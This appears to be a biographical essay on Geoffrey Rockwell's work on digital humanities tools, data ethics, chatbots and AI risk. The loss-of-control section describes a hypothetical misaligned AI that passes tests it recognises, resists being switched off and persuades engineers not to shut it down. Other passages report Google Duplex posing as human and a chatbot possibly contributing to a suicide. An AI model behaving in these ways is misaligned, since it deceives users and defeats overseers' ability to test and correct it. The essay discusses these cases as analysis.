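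The authors complained that some critics are impossible to satisfy. A conclusion looks artificial to them if only a computer could have reached it, but if readers find it believable anyway, the computer seems unnecessary. The complaint is too generous to the method. A program can find a pattern that nobody had noticed but anyone can confirm on the page, and critics can fairly ask for more findings of that kind.

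### Whether a tool can be scholarship

A promotion committee may give more credit for a book about Voyant than for Voyant itself. Rockwell and the literary scholar Stephen Ramsay had both argued that building things is central to digital humanities. In *Developing Things* (2012), they asked whether a tool can be scholarship without an article to explain it. They first argued that skill, intellect or hard work is not enough to make an activity scholarship, as car repair, chess and coal mining show.

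A better defence is that a made object can convey an idea. At a 2007 conference, the media theorist Lev Manovich said something to the effect that a prototype is a theory and that its makers should stop apologising for it. Alan Galey and Stan Ruecker later argued that designers can use an experimental prototype to make a claim about how to design an interface, which peer reviewers can contest as they would a claim in an essay. Eighteenth-century lecturers similarly used orreries, mechanical models of the planets, to persuade audiences of how the solar system worked. Rockwell and Bradley had come close to this position in 1998, when they wrote that the best way to test a design philosophy was to build prototypes for scholars to try on real projects.

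Ramsay and Rockwell saw that this defence leaves out the tools scholars use every day. Someone using a concordance program is looking at the text, and the better the program works, the less they notice it. The program may still embody a theory. A concordance rests on the assumption that all the passages containing a word, when gathered, will agree with what the author intended. But users and reviewers can't see that assumption on the screen, so reviewers can't assess it. Publishing the source code helps a little, though few scholars read other people's code, and it may not reveal every assumption. In practice someone has to write an explanation, which the builders had hoped to avoid.

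Ramsay and Rockwell borrowed their answer from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of what happens when a machine takes a person's part in a conversation game. They proposed to ask what happens when building takes the place of writing. They argued that putting words on a page isn't scholarship in itself either, and that academics value writing for how it changes people's understanding. If building leads to changes as interesting as those from writing, it is, in their view, scholarship for all practical purposes.

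This standard is reasonable, but the objection remains. Ramsay and Rockwell did not show that any particular tool meets the standard, and they left builders to make that case for their own work. Most will have to do so in prose, as Rockwell and Sinclair did in their 246-page book to go with Voyant.

Natalia Cecire, in *Theory and the Virtues of Digital Humanities*, had criticised the field for having too little theory, and saw Ramsay's "move from reading to making" as a kind of theory without discourse. Rockwell had partly accepted the charge, comparing the field to a craft. Using the form he knew best, he and Ramsay also took up the subject in their two-part "Writing as Programming", which is a Socratic dialogue according to Brock University's *Digital Humanities Compendium*.

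Rockwell returned to the subject in *On Making in the Digital Humanities* (2023), which he co-edited with Nyhan, Alexandra Ortolja-Baird and Sinclair, who died before it was published. The collection is about the scholarship involved in developing digital projects, and the editors dedicated it to John Bradley. Rockwell's other edited volume, *Right Research* (2021), came out of the online conferences at KIAS. He edited it with Chelsea Miya and Oliver Rossier, and its contributors look at how universities can reduce the environmental impact of research, including flights to conferences.

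## What Rockwell has said about the ethics of AI

Rockwell came to the ethics of AI through surveillance. In July 2014, a year after newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency, a working group at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, discussed ethics and big data. Rockwell, Bettina Berendt and Marco Büchler turned those discussions into an article for the German journal of artificial intelligence. Its abstract, which appears in Digital Humanities Now's *Is it Research or is it Spying?* (2015), begins with the question of how to be a "knowledge scientist" after Snowden. They applied the question to AI, computational linguistics and the digital humanities, because researchers in all three fields might be helping to build a surveillance society.

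Their main concern was teaching. Students from these fields find jobs in corporate analytics and intelligence services, so the authors thought teachers should get them to think about ethics first. Much the same methods that help scholars work out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet in 1790 can also be used to work out who wrote an anonymous blog post last week.

### Data and the people in it

Two years later, Rockwell and Berendt shifted their attention from analysing data to collecting it. *Information Wants to Be Free, Or Does It?* (Rockwell and Berendt 2017) discusses datafication, the process of turning human activity and culture into data that machines can process. They stressed that datafication begins with the decision about what to capture, before anyone scans a page. They also thought it had become dangerously easy, because people now post and label their own photographs, whereas a spy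 once had to steam open letters and write reports.

They used their own field's behaviour as an example. A team at Alberta was trying out a program for collecting tweets when Gamergate broke out, a 2014 controversy over video games in which many women faced online harassment. The team began saving tweets with the hashtag and added material from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The team realised they had to think about the ethics of keeping the material only when they started depositing it in a data repository. They then published a preliminary ethics statement with selected parts of the data.

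The paper's title comes from a remark that Stewart Brand made at a hackers' conference in 1984. Rockwell and Berendt reviewed the reasons people give for opening up information: citizens need it to hold governments to account, librarians treat access as a founding principle, and programmers who share code benefit one another. They accepted much of this but replied that information, unlike people, has no rights or wants, and that someone's freedom to speak doesn't give a scholar permission to store what they said.

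They also questioned whose permission counts. In some Indigenous communities a story belongs to the community, and a teller passes it on to the right person at the right moment, so no individual can consent to putting it in an open archive. They drew on the philosopher Linda Alcoff's worry that academics who speak for other people may drown them out. They asked what right a critic of the Gamergate community had to build an archive of it.

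Rockwell and Berendt declined to offer a solution, and thought a code of conduct could be no more than a start. They wanted researchers to keep asking these questions throughout a project, guided by the ethics of care, an approach in moral philosophy that starts from people's responsibilities within particular relationships. *Why a Humanist Ethics of Datafication Can't Survive a Posthuman World* (2018), a reply in the same journal, called their essay "all too Humanist". A more practical difficulty is that responsibilities to different people can conflict. Someone who sent abuse during Gamergate might want their tweets deleted, while the person they abused might want the evidence kept. Rockwell and Berendt give researchers good reasons to listen to both people, but no way to choose between them.

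### Google Duplex and "care and repair"

Rockwell next applied these ideas to a commercial AI system in his talk *Ethics of Datafication*, using a phone call by Google's voice assistant Duplex as a case study. In the call, which Google presented on 8 May 2018, Duplex booked an appointment at a hair salon, saying "um" and "mm-hmm", without telling the receptionist it was a machine. The talk's slides are undated but cite work from 2019, so he gave it that year or later.

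He measured Duplex against principles that others had proposed for AI and for voice systems, and found that it failed on transparency, identity and consent. He also noted that Google had trained it on anonymised phone conversations. The people on those calls therefore had a stake in the system, as did the receptionist.

Rockwell then argued that principles were not enough. He quoted Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that AI development, unlike medicine, lacked common aims and duties to the people it serves, professional norms, proven ways to put principles into practice, and strong accountability. Companies treated ethics as one step in development or as public relations, and Rockwell asked why it couldn't generate ideas instead. He finished with the ethics of care, under which a developer should ask who the stakeholders are, how to care for them, and who will keep caring for them after the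 launch.

Rockwell's own example makes a stronger case for principles than he did. Three plain requirements were enough to show what was wrong with the salon call, and a company could have met the first two with one opening sentence. Care is more useful when considering the people in the training data, whom the receptionist's objection would not cover.

According to Linnaeus University's abstract for a 2021 webinar, Rockwell planned to argue for "an ethic of care and repair" for digital archives, because faults in them can have a "cascading impact". He thought humanists could help because they had long experience of curating the cultural record.

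Together, the abstract, the 2017 paper and the slides imply fairly specific steps, though the abstract doesn't set out a procedure. For example, if a company wanted to train a booking system on 50,000 recorded calls to medical clinics, its staff would find out who is on the recordings and whether those people agreed to this use before collecting anything. Removing the names wouldn't be enough, because a caller may describe an illness that a neighbour would recognise. The staff would also check who is missing, such as patients who gave up because the clinic had nobody who spoke their language, and write down where the calls came from and what had been cut.

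Repair comes after the data is released. If a caller asks to be removed, or the system turns out to misrecognize older people's speech, somebody has to correct the data and tell everyone who has copied it or trained a model on it. This responsibility lasts as long as people use the data, so ticking every box on a checklist does not end it.

The approach is also expensive, because deleting a call from the collection doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and the model would have to be retrained. It gets harder to follow as datasets grow, since no company could ask the writers of billions of web pages what they want. A company could honour requests to opt out, negotiate with organisations that represent a community, or leave some sources alone, but it can't have the respectful relationship with each person that Rockwell and Berendt had in mind. Their ethic suits archives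 and specialised datasets better than the training of large language models.

### Chatbots and the Eliza effect

Rockwell returned to dialogue, the subject of his thesis, in an article for The Conversation that he wrote between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and February 2024. It is the most optimistic of his statements on AI. He recalled that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates thinks dialogue is better than a speech because a speech can't adapt to its listener. Essays and textbooks can't adapt either. A chatbot can respond to the person using it, so Rockwell suggested that students might learn from "these chattering machines".

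Rockwell made a fictional ethics professor on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them, and invited readers to ask it questions. In his classes, he asked students to generate dialogues with various chatbots. They had to consider what a dialogue is for and what makes one work, which gave them a reason to reread ancient dialogues. He also proposed that teachers worried about plagiarism train students to use AI for ideas and alternative approaches, and to edit the results into a coherent whole.

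Rockwell warned readers not to trust everything the professor told them. He had tried and failed to get it to admit that pretending to be human to fool people is unethical.

The exercise fits his theory of dialogue. In *Defining Dialogue*, he described readers who judge between the speakers from outside the conversation. Someone chatting with a bot is inside it and lacks that distance. Students who have to script, record and assess a dialogue regain some of the distance because they become its authors. People who ask a chatbot for medical or political advice at home usually don't do any of this.

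Rockwell also thought that dialogue explained the public's sudden interest in AI. In the University of Alberta's *Leading researcher aims to create a meeting of minds* of February 2024, he remarked that nobody had paid much attention to AI until developers optimised a language model for dialogue. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, since his own institute had held a conference on AI in 2019. But OpenAI had offered programmers access to its earlier language models since 2020 and drew far less response, which supports his view. ChatGPT was also free and needed no programming, so dialogue can't be the only explanation.

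Rockwell gave a talk called "The Eliza Effect: Data Ethics for Machine Learning" on 23 March 2023 (University of Alberta, *Annual Public Lecture in Philosophy*, 2023). The Eliza effect is people's tendency to attribute understanding to a program that converses. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, played a therapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Rockwell later retold the story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked her boss to leave the room because her conversation with ELIZA had become so personal. His explanation was that humans evolved to attribute intelligence "where it isn't necessarily there".

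### The December 2023 interview

Rockwell's fullest statement about AI risk is an interview with Alona Fyshe, a computing scientist at Alberta. Amii (2023) published an edited transcript on 4 December. Rockwell said his thoughts on large language models varied from day to day as he played with them, but he was "not particularly worried about the singularity", the idea that AI will at some point improve so fast that it escapes human control or understanding. He disagreed with people who saw language models as a sign that artificial general intelligence, and then superintelligence, was very close. He also tended not to think that the alignment of superintelligence was the ethical problem "we're dealing with right now".

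He did consider several problems immediate. Language models reflect the biases in their training data, and this matters more when outsiders can't see how organisations use them. He was particularly worried about uses "out of sight", such as a government office relying on a model or a bank using one to decide a credit score. He wanted society to benefit from what he called extraordinary advances while keeping some transparency and accountability.

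Fyshe feared that ChatGPT could persuade people of things that aren't true. Rockwell agreed, and added that it could be used to manipulate people deliberately. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, had tried to aim advertisements at small groups of voters. He said a campaign could use a chatbot to target dialogue in the same way, and that dialogue would probably sway people more. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a person's doubts, and the Eliza effect may lead that person to trust it as they would someone who understood them.

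His remedy was AI literacy. He wanted people to know that a language model predicts which words should come next and doesn't understand what they write as they do. Knowing this may help a little against the Eliza effect, but Weizenbaum's secretary presumably knew she was typing to a program and still wanted privacy.

### Present harms and loss of control

Rockwell's forecast that language models didn't show general AI to be near now looks wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Prindle Institute's *The Value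 of Human-Made Goods* placed the result among months of AI achievements in mathematics. In philosophy, Rockwell's own discipline, Strohmaier predicted in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that AI systems will drive a significant portion of research, but also reported that journals were receiving many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

People who took the chatbots of 2023 as a sign that much more powerful systems were coming predicted the next three years better than those who didn't, though there has been no singularity. Rockwell's point about predicting words doesn't support the opposite forecast. Even if models understand nothing in the human sense, Claude found, with Alpöge's guidance, a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over 160 years. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, since a computer can check a proof and there is no comparable way to check a philosophical argument.

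Rockwell's view of priorities still partly holds. Bias and hidden use are present problems on any forecast. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan because of a biased model is worse off whether superintelligence is five years away or fifty. But whether aligning superintelligence is also a present problem, which he doubts, depends on how much time is left and how long the work takes. If dangerous systems were ten years off and making them safe took fifteen, researchers would already be late.

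A researcher who worries most about loss of control would add that developers train a model by rewarding its behaviour and have no reliable way to read its goals. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking on superintelligence raises the question of how anyone could then tell real safety from "surface behavior". A system with the wrong goals that could recognise a test would have a reason to pass it, so good results would be weak evidence of safety.

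The second part of the case is that some mistakes can't be undone. A bank can fix its credit model and compensate the customer. Nobody could make a similar repair if a system was better than its operators at planning and persuasion and resisted being switched off. Experts can also be badly wrong about their own inventions. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) opened a talk on the risks of superintelligence with Castle Bravo, the American bomb test of 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. They had good theories of nuclear physics, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of what training will produce. On this view, even a fairly small chance of losing control should take priority over harms that are certain but repairable.

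This is a strong argument for starting now, but it is less convincing about how much other work to give up, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk and people who lose a loan or a benefit today may never recover it. Some work also serves both purposes. For example, regulators need to know where organisations use AI and who is responsible for it in either case. Rockwell's worry about persuasion also applies to both, since a chatbot that can persuade voters might also persuade an engineer not to shut it down.

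Rockwell's priorities are sensible for a philosopher who knows about archives and dialogue. Applying the same ranking to everyone would require an argument that he didn't give in the interview, and the events of 2026 have made that argument harder to make.

The research programme he has advised since 2025 covers both the short- and long-term risks of the most advanced AI systems, according to CIFAR. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, reported that in March 2026 CIFAR awarded over a million dollars to eight projects that approach AI safety through the social sciences and humanities. Rockwell's seat on the programme's council shows that he is willing to advise on long-term risks, but not that he now ranks them any higher.

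### Learning ethics from cases

Much of Rockwell's other work on AI ethics has been about teaching it. *Introduction to Ethics in the Age of Smart Systems* (Berendt, Chee and Rockwell, 2022) presents nine articles that grew out of online events in early 2021. In one, Rockwell and four colleagues catalogued the AI products used in schools and examined the new ethical obligations these products create for teachers. Another describes "Ethics for Nerds", a series of courses for computer science students.

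Rockwell then helped to produce teaching material. In October 2024 the *International Review of Information Ethics* published a special issue of case studies, which he introduced with Peter Andes, Vanessa-Lynn Wilkens and Nidhi Hegde, all at Alberta. In *Introduction* (Andes, Wilkens et al., 2024), they started from the premise that people who work with AI need the vocabulary to discuss ethics and have to become comfortable using it, and they thought discussing difficult cases was one way to learn. They had found plenty of single cases online but no substantial collection on AI, so they gave contributors a template and added discussion questions, activities and further reading.

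Two of the cases take up Rockwell's earlier concerns. In one, a teacher of nine- and ten-year-olds uses ChatGPT to generate Cree star stories for a lesson meant to further reconciliation. The model learned mostly from Western material, so the lesson may misrepresent the people it is supposed to honour. Rockwell and Berendt had raised the question of who may tell a community's stories in 2017, when writing about archives. The other case concerns a man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that may have contributed to his death. It shows how much harm can follow when a vulnerable person confides in a program.

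The issue is more favorable to principles than Rockwell was in 2021. One article defends them with a method based on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties and must judge which one matters most when they conflict. Such a method could help with the Gamergate tweets, where one person may want them deleted and another may need them as evidence.

The introduction gives no evidence that discussing cases changes what developers build. Of the four things Mittelstadt found missing from AI, discussion might supply shared norms and some practice in applying principles. It can't create legal accountability, and an engineer who has learned to describe a problem well may still have a manager who wants to release the product quickly.

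Rockwell has since turned to accountability as well. In a conference keynote on "Responsible AI", prepared after he became an AI chair in 2024, he planned to use the case of Jake Moffatt to ask who is morally responsible for a chatbot and how digital humanities scholars can use AI responsibly. Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, and the airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline in February 2024.

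No paper or talk from 2025 or 2026 has been found in which he revises his views on superintelligence, though he may have discussed the subject on his blog. No published study by him of how people have talked about AI over time has been found either. In February 2024 he was writing a book on dialogue and AI that was to cover the history of cultural discourse about AI and the conversations people might have with chatbots. It doesn't seem to be out yet, since the newest book on his Amii profile is from 2023.
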